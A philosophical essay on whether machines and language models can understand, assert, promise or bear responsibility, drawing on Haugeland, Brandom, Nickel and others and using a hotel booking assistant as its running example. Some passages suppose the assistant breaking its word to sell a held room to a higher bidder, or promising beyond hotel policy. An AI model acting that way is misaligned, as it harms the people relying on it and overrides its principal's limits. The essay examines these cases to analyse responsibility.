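In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains that, in his view, a computer has no sense of self, and therefore no sense of being diminished or enlarged by what happens to it. Some stories make sense only to someone who knows what guilt, shame or embarrassment is like. One of Haugeland's examples is a story that a person couldn't translate into German without seeing what was embarrassing about it.

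Suppose a guest complains that she brought her new in-laws to see Room 12 and found a stranger in the bed. A program could record that the room was occupied and print an apology, but if Haugeland is right, it would not understand why she mentioned her in-laws.

This complaint is about understanding stories and doesn't obviously apply to promises, since a clerk who can't feel embarrassment can still owe somebody a room. Haugeland later made a stronger claim, that nobody can be right or wrong about anything without caring about getting it right.

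### Being prepared to give something up

Haugeland defended this claim in "Truth and Rule-Following", in his book *Having Thought* (1998). Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, says Haugeland set out to show that neither biological nor social rules provide a foundation for telling the truth. Like Brandom, Haugeland rejects social rules as a foundation because a whole community can be wrong. Everyone in a hotel can be mistaken about whether Room 12 is free, even though a village can't be mistaken about how its own people greet one another.

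To explain how that is possible, Haugeland distinguishes between two kinds of skill. "Mundane" skills are for recognising and handling things, such as recognising a rook and moving it in a straight line. "Constitutive" skills are for telling whether those things meet the standards for their kind. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* gives the example of someone who sees a deer in the distance, walks closer and sees a cow. The findings conflict only because deer don't turn into cows. Someone who dropped that standard whenever it caused trouble would never have to admit a mistake.

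For Haugeland, being wrong about something requires commitment to a standard. When findings conflict, a committed person looks for the error. If she keeps failing to find one, she must be prepared to give up the whole way of thinking that produced the conflict. In an interview with Pagondiotis, in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he describes both attitudes in scientists, who ordinarily care whether theory and observation agree and sometimes have to face the possibility of abandoning the theory.

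The hotel's assistant might find that the reservation table lists Room 12 as free while the door lock shows that someone went in at noon. If it only reports the table's entry, the conflict makes no difference to it. If it treats the conflict as a sign of error and checks with the housekeeper, it is doing part of what Haugeland asks. But if the same conflict appears every day because the hotel has started renting rooms by the hour in the afternoon, the assistant would have to give up its assumption that a room has at most one guest per date.

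*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects to Haugeland's claim that changing the standards changes the game. If he is right, a standard can be unworkable but never mistaken. Suppose we discovered that all cats had always been robots. It seems we would have learned something surprising about cats, but on Haugeland's view we would have to say that there had never been any cats. Similarly, the assistant might have been wrong about what it takes for a room to be free.

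The paper also criticises his suggestion that beliefs must be rational to count as beliefs. Almost everyone has some inconsistent beliefs, so that test would exclude people as well as machines. Someone could accept both objections and still agree that a speaker who would never revise anything isn't holding herself to a standard.

### Could a computer refuse?

Haugeland told Pagondiotis that he was "quite confident" that computational machines can't take responsibility. He argued that people can choose whether to follow rules, whereas a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. Someone might reply that a person who refuses out of conscience is only obeying a higher-priority rule of her own. Haugeland called this reply absurd "and even vile", but he said little about why it is false.

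Haugeland's own response to another argument suggests a problem. John Searle (1980) imagined himself in a room, answering messages in Chinese by following English instructions for manipulating the characters. He wouldn't understand Chinese, however good the answers were, and he concluded that a computer running the same instructions wouldn't either. Haugeland replied that Searle was only playing the processor, which nobody had ever suggested would understand Chinese. The hope was that the whole system would.

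The same applies to refusal. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to give Room 12 to a tour party, and it declines because it has told a guest it will hold the room. The processor has executed every instruction in the program, but the system has refused the manager. To show that this isn't a real refusal, Haugeland would need an argument about the system. He might say that the assistant has nothing at stake in keeping its word, but that argument is about caring, and the point about processors adds nothing to it.

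Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed Haugeland's view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He contrasts reckoning, the kind of calculation that computers do well, with judgement, which requires commitment to the world and not just to one's own representation of it. An assistant that only reckons would work with the entry for Room 12, while one with judgement would treat the entry as correct only if it matched the actual room. Smith knew that machine learning had been successful, but he thought that it was still reckoning. He also thought that no method proposed by 2019 would lead to judgement, though this claim does not extend to every possible machine.

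### Brandom's version of the thesis

The programs that Haugeland criticised in 1979 stored facts as strings of symbols and manipulated them according to explicit rules, an approach he later called "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence". Its supporters often said that thinking just *is* manipulating symbols. In chapter 3 of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom argues that the thesis of artificial intelligence doesn't need this claim about symbols, and he restates the thesis as a claim about abilities.

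Someone who can multiply, subtract and compare numbers can do long division by using those abilities in the right order. The order is an algorithm, including instructions such as "if the remainder is smaller than the divisor, bring down the next digit". *A Defence of AI Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism* explains that Brandom calls this building up of an ability "algorithmic elaboration", and the reverse process "algorithmic decomposition". His version of the thesis is that there is a set of simpler abilities that meets two conditions:

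- An algorithm can combine them into the ability to take part in a discursive practice, one that a community could have even if it had no other.
- Something that takes part in no discursive practice could have each of them.

Without the requirement about non-speakers, the thesis would be trivial, since the list of simpler abilities could include "understands English". Brandom's version doesn't require the algorithm to run on an electronic computer, and it doesn't mention consciousness.

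### Knowing what to ignore

Brandom doubts the thesis because speakers have to reconsider their conclusions when they learn something new. As with the struck match, any new fact might cancel a conclusion that was good earlier. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic. A famous example is Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's 1960 sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader takes "pen" to mean a child's playpen, since boxes don't fit inside fountain pens. But Haugeland pointed out to Pagondiotis that if the sentence before it is "They never found the microfilm," the box may be tiny and the pen may be for writing.

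A program could store the sizes of boxes and pens, but the hard part is getting it to recognize that size matters here and that thousands of other stored facts don't. Checking every combination of facts quickly becomes impossible as the number of facts grows. Haugeland said that researchers worked on this problem for at least a generation and that their results were "never better than dismal", though he knew of no proof that it couldn't be solved.

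Brandom adds that a speaker could consider an unlimited number of facts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When Fodor switches on his fridge, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and a sensible person ignores this. Similarly, when someone checks into Room 12, Room 22 acquires the property of being above an occupied room, and the number of occupied rooms may become prime. The assistant has to ignore nearly all of these changes, but it can't have a permanent rule to ignore them, because if a plumber wants to drill through the floor of Room 22, it matters that somebody is asleep underneath.

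A dog in the lobby doesn't need to ignore the property of being above an occupied room, because it can't think about that property. Speakers can think about endlessly many such properties because they can combine words to describe them. Brandom concludes that a non-speaker couldn't have the ability to ignore the right ones, and he doubts that an algorithm could produce this ability from those that non-speakers do have.

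*A Defence of AI Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism* replies that creatures without language also have to update their beliefs, and that a change to one belief may affect any of the others. A dog that hears its owner's car outside has to revise some of its expectations and leave others alone. If animals can do this without language, defenders of AI functionalism can use the same ability to explain how speakers do it. Brandom could answer that the dog has far fewer properties to deal with, but he would then need to show that speakers face a different kind of problem, not just a larger one.

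### Learning to talk, and the conversational test

Training is another way to get from simple abilities to complex ones. A teacher sets a child a task, corrects her, and chooses the next task based on how she did. The teacher doesn't need to know how to break the new ability down into steps the child can already perform. The teacher relies on the child catching on, which depends on what the child is like. Brandom thinks we can discover what training will achieve only by experience. His argument about algorithms therefore doesn't rule out a machine that is trained to talk.

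He also accepts the British mathematician Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to keep up in an open-ended conversation. If sapience is the ability to take part in discursive practice, a machine that can really converse already has it, and we don't need to look for a further thought process behind the conversation. (The philosophers Bert Heinrichs and Sebastian Knell later doubted that the test is enough.) Any actual test is finite, so a good performance is only evidence that the machine could keep conversing as well.

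Searle would object that the machine might converse without being conscious of anything. Frápolli and Wischin (2019) interviewed Brandom in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle* and asked him about this kind of objection. He answered that it wrongly assumes that sapience requires sentience. He said that electronic computers could in principle be "discursive creatures", and that their not being living organisms doesn't settle the matter.

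Brandom's answer depends on his view of sapience. Haugeland could accept that a machine with no feelings might say all the right things, but he could still deny that it was making claims, because nothing would matter to it. Brandom would ask whether this made a difference to how the machine used and responded to reasons. If it didn't, he would have no grounds for denying that the machine was a speaker.

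### Joining a practice or starting one

In the same interview, Brandom distinguishes two things computers might do. They might join our discursive practice, using words that people have already made meaningful. Or a group of computers might start their own practice, giving meaning to the messages they send one another without our help. He sees no reason in principle why either is impossible, but thinks the second would be much harder.

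The hotel's assistant would only have to join an existing practice of giving reasons. Guests already know what "free" and "hold" mean, and they would correct it if it used the words wrongly. Two booking programs that exchanged codes at night would have a harder task if nobody had given the codes a meaning. They would have to start the practice themselves by treating each other's messages as claims that somebody could challenge and defend.

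Brandom thinks giving reasons requires more than following norms, and he treats the difference as sharp. He told Frápolli and Wischin that some non-human primates can probably follow norms, but that he knew of no evidence that they keep separate track of commitments and entitlements, or that they track how these pass from one claim to another. By the same standard, a program that only sorted messages into acceptable and unacceptable ones wouldn't be a speaker.

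He also holds that all other speech acts depend on assertion: "You cannot say 'shut the door!' unless you can say 'the door is shut.'" If this is right, the assistant can't promise to hold Room 12 unless it can also claim that the room is being held. A program that had a button marked "promise" but couldn't make claims wouldn't be making promises, even if guests found the button useful.

Brandom said that computers were already "second-class members" of our discursive community, because people use them to extend their senses and treat them as reporters. But he thought non-monotonic reasoning was the biggest technical obstacle to full membership. Neural networks had solved problems that explicit programming could not, but he wasn't sure this problem was "of the right shape" for them. He added that we don't understand our own ability to reason this way well enough to say.

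He also complained that there were no good formal representations of such reasoning. Brandom and Ulf Hlobil have since offered one in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024). But a program with a formal account of which inferences are good would still need a way to decide which facts to ignore when a guest writes at five o'clock.

### Do all minds have to give reasons?

Brandom's account might allow machines to have minds, but only if they take part in a discursive practice as we do. Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, argues that the account can't support this restriction. Brandom had criticised Dennett for explaining belief by what an interpreter would attribute without explaining what makes something an interpreter. Roden thinks that Brandom also relies on interpreters without explaining what makes something one.

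Roden's argument starts from Hattiangadi's objection that sanctions fit many norms at once. If a ticket-taker in a community without language lets in people with tickets, her behaviour fits a rule that admits all ticket-holders, but also one that admits only ticket-holders born within five miles. One could reply that she is following whichever rule a good interpreter would find in her behaviour. Roden answers that we then need to know who could count as a good interpreter, and we have only our own ways of interpreting people to go on. We can't tell from these what every possible mind must be like.

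Roden asks us to consider a "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure and remain an agent. To plan such changes, it would have to predict their effects in detail, and talk of beliefs and intentions would be too coarse to help. Roden concludes that creatures like us couldn't interpret it in those terms either, although other kinds of creature might understand it differently.

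If such an agent is possible, it could have a mind without having anything we would recognise as a commitment. But it's hard to see how a guest could accept a promise from it. She would have no reason to think that whatever wrote "I will hold it until six" at noon would still have that aim at one. The agent could fix this by leaving part of itself unchanged so that others could rely on it, but it would then be useful to describe that part in terms of intentions. So Roden's objection, if it succeeds, counts against Brandom's account as a claim about what any mind must be like. It does much less damage to the account as a description of what the assistant would have to do to be bound by its message.

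The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani uses Brandom's ideas to argue that artificial minds are possible. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), he accepts that syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, doesn't produce meaning by itself, but he thinks it does when combined with interaction. On this view, an expression gets its meaning from how speakers justify its use to one another, so Searle would be wrong to look for meaning inside the Chinese room. Negarestani imagines building an artificial mind in stages and raising it among others, like a child.

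This gives machines a way to start a practice as well as join one, but the kind of interaction matters a great deal. If two booking programs exchange messages without either having to justify anything, then on Negarestani's own account the exchange does not give their messages meaning. Roden objects that Negarestani, like Brandom, is not entitled to assume that every serious intelligence must be able to take part in discourse. But Negarestani doesn't need that assumption to argue that *some* artificial minds are possible.

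### What depended on hand-written programs

Brandom's account of what speakers have to do is the same for any machine, however its engineers built it. But his doubt that an algorithm could do this is most convincing for an algorithm that a programmer writes by hand, because she would have to decide in advance which facts matter to which conclusions.

Engineers who train a neural network don't have to make those decisions, but the network that training produces still runs on a computer as an algorithm. It multiplies and adds numbers, applies some simple functions and passes on the results. A pocket calculator can multiply and add without taking part in any discursive practice. If a trained network ever learned to talk, it would therefore meet both of Brandom's conditions, and the thesis he doubted would be true.

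This also reveals a gap in Brandom's argument about ignoring things. Even if no non-speaker can ignore the right properties, the conditions don't require that ability to be one of the simpler ones the algorithm starts with. The algorithm could produce it by combining them, just as people do long division by combining simpler abilities. Brandom could add a condition that each step must make sense as a part of reasoning or talking, but then his argument would only apply to programs that people can write and understand step by step. Whether present models can ignore the right properties is an empirical question.

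Haugeland's demand that a speaker should care also applies to machine learning, as Smith saw, and not just to hand-written programs. A trained assistant might be excellent at judging relevance. It might correctly judge that a burst pipe affects whether someone can sleep in Room 12 and that a prime number of occupied rooms doesn't. It might even treat its message to the guest as relevant to what it does at five o'clock, weigh it against a higher offer, and still sell the room to the higher bidder.

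## Who answers for what a machine says?

If the assistant sells Room 12 to a higher bidder at five o'clock, the first guest will probably be angry. Many philosophers think she can sensibly blame only the hotel. On this view, a machine's words can bind people but not the machine, so the hotel made the promise through the assistant. Most people already treat machines this way. The reasons for doing so are less obvious, and some of the reasons for excusing programs would also excuse hotels.

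### Resentment and frustration

The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that resentment is a response to the ill will or indifference that one person shows another. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, gives the example of a passenger on a crowded bus who feels angry when a man steps on her toe. If he did so only because the bus lurched, her toe hurts just as much, but she has no reason to resent him.

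Some people are exempt in a more general way. A commentary from the Open University distinguishes agents who were temporarily not fully responsible from those who are not fully responsible because of who or how they are, such as a child. Strawson thinks we can appropriately take an "objective attitude" to the second group, which means managing or training them instead of resenting them. An engineer takes this attitude to the timer that releases rooms at 1.44 p.m. when she repairs it without resenting it. If this is also the right attitude to the assistant, the guest's normative expectations would seem to concern only the hotel, and the guest could only predict what the assistant will do.

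In 2010 the philosophers Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes asked whether trusting a device can mean more than judging it reliable. On some theories, trusting something is just making a sensible bet on it, so a good lift is as trustworthy as a good friend. Other theories require the trusted party to have certain motives. The three philosophers concluded that this second kind of theory doesn't straightforwardly apply to intelligent systems that interact with users or to large systems that combine people and equipment.

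*Trust in Technological Systems* (Nickel 2011) describes an attitude between prediction and trust in a person. Someone works on a manuscript all day and clicks "save", and the next morning the file is gone. She is likely to be angry at the computer, whereas if she had only predicted that it would save the file, she ought to feel puzzled and revise her estimate. Nickel thinks her anger makes sense because she took herself to be *entitled* to the computer's performance. She may also be entitled to a vending machine's accepting her coin, because the machine is made for that and so is *supposed* to do it. She isn't entitled in the same way to a coin's landing heads, even if she has bet on heads.

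This entitlement is not a right against anybody. Nickel compares it with a baker's reliance on her own memory when she leaves dough to rise overnight. If she forgets the dough, she may be annoyed with herself, but she can't accuse anyone of breaking a duty. He also denies that trust in a machine is really trust in its makers. A driver who turns the key relies on the ignition to start the engine, and no employee of the car company performs that action.

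Anger is weak evidence for all this, because people also get angry at chairs they walk into, even though chairs aren't supposed to move out of the way. But a vending machine is supposed to produce a particular result, and a tossed coin isn't. Sellars's clock, which ought to strike on the quarter hour, is like the vending machine in this respect. So the guest may be right to think that the assistant was supposed to keep Room 12, which is more than a forecast that it would. But this doesn't imply that the assistant owes her the room, as a person who had promised it would.

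Anyone who wants someone to answer for what a machine says has to turn to people. In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes engineers as "standing behind" the artefacts on which others directly rely. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) argues that calling the artefacts themselves trustworthy is risky, because we may end up attributing responsibilities to things that cannot bear them.

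### Speaking for someone else

Unlike a car's ignition, the assistant tells the guest something, namely what the hotel will do. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) explains how someone else could be answerable for such a message when a machine produces it. He separates the message's content from its force, which is what a speaker does with it, such as asserting, warning or promising.

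A machine can be the author of content. Nickel's example is a set of driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that mentions a roundabout at step 110. Possibly no one had ever considered this route before, and no engineer could have predicted the text. A thermometer is different, because its designer knows what it will display at any given temperature. Nickel also thinks a machine's messages can be insincere in a limited sense. If a coffee retailer pays engineers to make a navigation system send drivers past its shops, the system misstates the fastest route by design, not because of a breakdown.

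But Nickel finds it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise. He therefore attributes the message's force to the person or company that deploys the system, and calls this arrangement *proxy speech*. For example, a father might send his eight-year-old daughter to buy whole wheat flour and let her choose the brand. She has to be able to talk to the shopkeeper and choose sensibly, but if anyone asks why the family needed whole wheat flour, her father is the one who should answer. Similarly, the hotel's assistant could choose the room and the words while the hotel makes the promise.

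Human proxies already work like this. *What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel, 2022) adapts an example from the philosopher Kirk Ludwig in which a spokesperson announces that the city council approves money for a bus station. The council approves the money through her announcement. She doesn't approve it herself, and may have voted against it.

Green and Michel ask when a machine performs a speech act and when it only conveys information. A brightly coloured frog conveys that it is poisonous without asserting anything, and a machine designed to convey information in sentences may do the same. They imagine a system called Traffic I, which photographs speeding cars and posts letters demanding 50 euros. The system has a goal, but they doubt it asserts that the driver owes the money, because we can explain its behaviour without supposing that it represents anything to itself.

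Their second imaginary machine, RobotCop, patrols a motorway, asks drivers why they were speeding, and decides between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel argue that the best way to explain its behaviour would be to attribute beliefs and objectives to it. It would treat some of its representations as describing the world and others as describing how to change it, and draw inferences from both. It wouldn't need to be conscious or have the complicated intentions that philosophers following Paul Grice build into their accounts of communication, in which a speaker intends to affect a hearer partly through the hearer's recognising that intention. A clerk who writes to taxpayers for the state of Missouri probably has no such intentions either, yet his letters contain genuine demands because he writes within the limits of what the state has committed itself to demanding. RobotCop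 would speak for its police department in the same way. Green and Michel claim only that such a machine is technologically possible.

They criticise Nickel for saying that existing systems satisfy the conditions for speech "to a substantial degree", since nobody promises to a degree. But it makes little difference to who answers which of them is right. A driver who gets a letter from Traffic I has to pay the city just as she would if an officer had written it. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* takes no position on whether language models perform speech acts, but argues that the words they produce are real words with their usual meanings, because the models are sensitive to grammar. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of a sentence would contain no words. Even this modest claim may be enough here, because a hotel needs words to promise anything through its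 assistant, and it can supply the rest by putting the assistant in charge of the bookings.

Proxy speech is hardest to apply when a machine exceeds what its principal, the party it speaks for, has committed itself to. Green and Michel's argument covers only machines that stay within those commitments. Suppose the hotel's policy is to hold rooms only until four, but the assistant promises to hold one until six. The argument doesn't settle whether the hotel has promised anything. Nickel saw that firms might exploit this, and imagined an airline whose automated ticket seller kept selling at the old price after a price rise. The airline might say that it never intended to sell at that price, so the agreements don't bind it. If the machine can't be responsible either, nobody is. Nickel answers that legal and institutional rules partly determine for whom a machine speaks, so the theory of proxy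 speech isn't enough by itself to establish who owes the guest her room.

### Tools that seem to know things

Bert Heinrichs and Sebastian Knell published the most direct application of Sellars and Brandom to this dispute in 2021. They had in mind systems such as Amazon's, whose recommendations amount to the statement "You will like this book." That looks like a claim to knowledge. It is often right, and customers rely on it. If a friend asks a customer how he knows he'll like a book, he can reply that Amazon recommended it, and few people would find that strange. He may also infer that a friend with similar tastes would enjoy the book and buy her a copy.

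Heinrichs and Knell give two more impressive examples. One is a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Each of its moves seems to amount to a claim that it is the best available. The other is a neural network that its developers trained on 129,450 clinical images of skin lesions. It did as well as 21 dermatologists at classifying lesions, and on a phone it might report that a mole is harmless.

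Each of these systems seems to have entered the space of reasons, but as Brandom said, anyone who makes a claim takes on a responsibility to defend it. A customer can question a bookseller about her recommendations, but he can't question a recommendation system. Heinrichs and Knell think people find such systems alien because they seem to make claims but don't behave as someone who makes claims should.

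Their solution is that AI systems make no claims. Making a claim means undertaking a commitment, which requires understanding oneself as standing in normative relations to others, and the systems most likely can't do that. The systems are therefore sophisticated tools. We are tempted to think that they know things, as we aren't with a thermometer, only because they are so complex and find patterns that we can't see.

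So in practice the user has to answer for what she does with the output. A doctor whose program reports a hidden disease can't present the report to her patient as a colleague's diagnosis. She can cite it as evidence, as she would a sound in her stethoscope. But she understands how the stethoscope works, and Heinrichs and Knell suggest that if nobody can check how the program reached its result, perhaps she shouldn't count it as evidence at all. This seems too strict. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a program's good track record is also a reason to believe its results.

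Part of the case is already out of date, because the hotel's guest can now ask a language model how it knows that Room 12 is free and get an answer in complete sentences. Since people can question these systems as they can question the bookseller, the argument now depends on the claim that the systems can't adopt normative attitudes. Heinrichs and Knell admit that they have no test for this. They doubt that Brandom's appeal to sanctions could supply one, and suspect that his theory is still partly behaviourist. They also point out that much conversation consists of questions and polite phrases, so a machine could converse well without exchanging reasons. But they don't propose another test, and say that perhaps nobody knows which capacities are required.

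They don't mean their claim about machines to be dogmatic. They expect that the space of reasons may have grey areas at its edges, such as a dog barking at a stranger, and they allow that reasons may one day be binding for machines too. But without a test, we couldn't tell whether that had happened. The tool view is then a reasonable default for a hotel manager, who needs somebody to be responsible tonight, but it gives a philosopher less reason to believe that the assistant has no commitments.

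### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion from a premise that most writers on the ethics of AI already accept. Their argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. To assert something is to perform an act, and others can hold a speaker responsible for it.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. So machines don't assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
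4. So a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if some person accepts responsibility for it.

Sparrow and Flenady take the first premise from Brandom. A two-year-old who walks in and cheerfully announces that the house is on fire doesn't mean it, because he isn't about to grab his favourite toy and run. So an assertion commits a speaker to suitable actions as well as to further claims. Sparrow and Flenady note that ChatGPT can often say that whatever is red is coloured, but that it can't stop at a red light or answer for failing to stop. The hotel's assistant can act on some of what it says, since it can say that it is holding Room 12 and also block the room in the database. But it isn't obvious that it can answer for failing to block the room.

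For the second premise, Sparrow and Flenady quote several philosophers who agree that machines aren't responsible but disagree about why. Deborah Johnson thinks that computers lack mental states and freedom, while Carissa Véliz regards algorithms as mere tools. Sparrow and Flenady draw on Wittgenstein for their own explanation. They argue that we can hold someone responsible only if it makes sense to imagine her feeling remorse, and that we rely on her face and tone of voice to tell remorse from irritation at being caught. Because a machine has no expressive body, the distinction doesn't apply to it, and we wouldn't know what would make it true that the machine was sorry.

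Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that this explanation is controversial, but stress that their argument doesn't need it, since anyone who thinks for any reason that machines can't be responsible should accept the testimony gap. That is a strength, but it also means that the argument is only as good as the reader's own grounds for premise 2. A reader who rejects the point about faces and has no other reason can support the premise only by noting that many people believe it.

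The two premises may also be about different kinds of responsibility. The consensus on machines concerns *moral* responsibility, which goes with blame and punishment, while Brandom's speaker is responsible for giving reasons when somebody challenges her. A young child can have the second kind without fully having the first. A six-year-old who says the cat is in the garden can answer when her mother asks how she knows, and she can take the claim back if the cat walks in from the kitchen. She is making an assertion, although we wouldn't punish her for a careless one and Strawson would partly exempt her from resentment. If that is right, a machine that no one could properly punish might still be able to assert things. Sparrow and Flenady would reply that assertions are open to moral assessment, and that we can shame a speaker or exclude her from discussion. We do this to adults, but the six-year-old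 suggests that a speaker can make assertions before she is a full moral agent.

The step from 3 to 4 also needs care, because we learn a great deal from things that don't testify. Brandom allows that even his trained parrot's squawk is good evidence of something red nearby. Suppose a hiker finds an old thermometer, tests it in melting ice and boiling water, and then trusts it, though nobody has vouched for it. Sparrow and Flenady would say that she is now responsible for relying on it. This is plausible, but then the person who accepts responsibility in step 4 may be the user. It would be misleading to call the thermometer's reading "worthless" because nobody else has vouched for it.

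She can't pass a challenge back to the thermometer. Sparrow and Flenady think we overlook this because another person has nearly always vouched for a machine before we use it. If a clerk tells a guest that Room 12 is free because "the computer says so", he has excused himself but has not yet given her a reason to believe him. To justify the claim, he would have to say why the computer should be believed. He need not explain how it works. It may be enough that a person with a record of good judgement has watched it perform reliably for a long time. They add that a community can always withdraw its acceptance of such vouching, as a later court can overrule an earlier one, so vouching can only cover for the machine's inability to answer challenges, never remove it.

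The comparison with instruments fits the first half of the hotel's message but not the second. Good evidence about the program may entitle the guest to believe that Room 12 is free and will stay free until six. But that evidence, however strong, doesn't make anybody owe her the room.

### Companies have no faces either

The hotel is a company and has no face that could show remorse, yet guests hold it to its promises. If responsibility required an expressive body, the hotel could be responsible only in the sense that its members were, and sometimes no member did anything wrong. Each manager may have followed a sensible procedure, but the procedures together produced a double booking.

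In "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021), the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with companies. Both can be agents that pursue goals and affect the world without being human. In earlier work, List and Philip Pettit gave three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible: it faces a morally significant choice, it can understand and assess its options in moral terms, and it has the control needed to choose between them. Companies can meet these conditions through their boards and procedures. List tentatively concludes that AI systems might meet them too, and that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to someone else.

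This is a reason to doubt premise 2, since none of the three conditions mentions a body. But it doesn't show that the hotel's assistant meets them. At five o'clock the assistant faces a choice that matters to the guest, and Haugeland and Smith would dispute that it understands why the choice matters. The assistant also differs from a company in ways that List's comparison makes easy to miss. A company includes people who can feel ashamed of it and reform it, and it has money to compensate a guest. The assistant has no money, and the hotel can delete it or restore last week's version overnight. It is unclear how a guest could "hold it responsible" in a way that made any difference to it. An assistant with its own money and a lasting record would be a better candidate for responsibility, though having money wouldn't make it understand what it owes.

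### What courts and contracts do about it

Air Canada tried a defence close to the one Nickel imagined in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died, and a chatbot on the company's website told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The chatbot linked to another page of the site, which ruled out claims after the journey. Air Canada refused to pay the difference, and argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

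The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had relied on it and lost money. The tribunal therefore did not need to decide whether anyone had made him a promise. It treated the chatbot's sentences as part of the company's website, which is the tool view in legal form. A Hamburg court took a similar approach in September 2025, when it issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about the funding of a German campaign group.

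In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which binds nobody until a state enacts it. Under its rules, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed what an automated system did. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the law attributes the system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out. But the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

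Suppose the guest pays a deposit and the assistant agrees to hold Room 12 until six, although the hotel's policy is to hold rooms only until four. A hold until six looks normal, so she can rely on it. If the assistant had offered her the room for the rest of the year for one euro, she should have realised something was wrong. These rules deal with the case that Green and Michel's argument leaves open. The outcome depends on what the guest could reasonably think the hotel had agreed to, not on the hotel's private policy or anything inside the machine.

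Guests have begun to send their own programs to book rooms, so the hotel needs to know who is responsible for what those programs agree to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates", digitally signed records of what a person has authorised. A guest might sign an instruction to book a room for tonight for no more than 150 euros. If she later disputes the charge, the hotel and the bank can compare the booking with what she signed. The record resembles Singh's list of commitments, but it is based on a person's signature, so nobody has to rely on the program's word.

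Legal liability and moral commitment can each exist without the other. English law has long refused to enforce a promise to keep an offer open if the other side gave nothing in return, so a hotel guest who paid no deposit might have no contract, even though most people would say the hotel had promised the room and ought to keep it. Lawmakers can also assign liability wherever it is useful. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, so that the robots themselves could be liable for damage. If a legislature did this for booking assistants, a guest could sue one. In many countries a merchant can already bring a claim against a ship, and a court may seize and sell it to pay him, even though a ship cannot make promises.

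## Are language models making assertions?

Philosophers were discussing whether machines can make claims long before millions of people used chatbots. To assert something is to claim that it is so and to become answerable for the claim. Brandom thinks that only those who can assert can promise. If he is right and the assistant's "Room 12 is free" isn't an assertion, then "I will hold it until six" isn't the assistant's own promise, even if it commits the hotel. A court can make the hotel pay for Room 12 without deciding whether the assistant claimed that the room was free.

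Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. First, people use chatbots because their output is often true and informative, which helps explain why firms keep making them, so informing people is arguably part of the output's function. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words. We complain when a chatbot invents a fact about a real hotel but not when it invents a hotel for a short story, as if only the first were presented as true. Third, chatbots behave rather like people who make claims. If a user writes "Are you sure?", a chatbot will usually defend, explain or retract what it said, whereas a speaking clock goes on reading out the time.

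Proxy speech can account for the hotel's assistant, since the hotel can make the claim through the program. But a general-purpose chatbot asked for the capital of Chad isn't acting as a proxy, because no person or company has endorsed its answer in advance. Williams and Bayne also use a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025). A proxy who reads out a script only passes on someone else's claim, and if chatbots do only that, they no more make claims of their own than talking clocks do. A proxy who decides for herself how to present her employer's view makes her own claims about what the employer thinks. If chatbots are supposed to be proxies of this second kind, we still have to ask whether they can make claims.

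Few of the disagreements below are about what chatbots do. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) traces disputes over these systems to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. *Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton 2025) says the parties conflate different questions about meaning and agency.

### Words without intentions

The most sweeping position is that the assistant's message doesn't mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intention, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. Ordinary speech gives their first premise some support. If two guests are called Ms Lee and a clerk says "Ms Lee has Room 12", the clerk's intention seems to determine which guest the sentence is about.

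One reply is that a model can borrow the meanings of its words. Somebody who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because she uses the word as experts do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this reply. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, reports a reason to doubt it that comes from the philosopher David Kaplan. To inherit the use of a word from earlier speakers, a speaker may have to intend to repeat the word they used. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject an idea close to inferentialism, that words get their meanings just from their relations to one another. They accept that people can learn true things from a model's output, and explain separately why the output seems meaningful.

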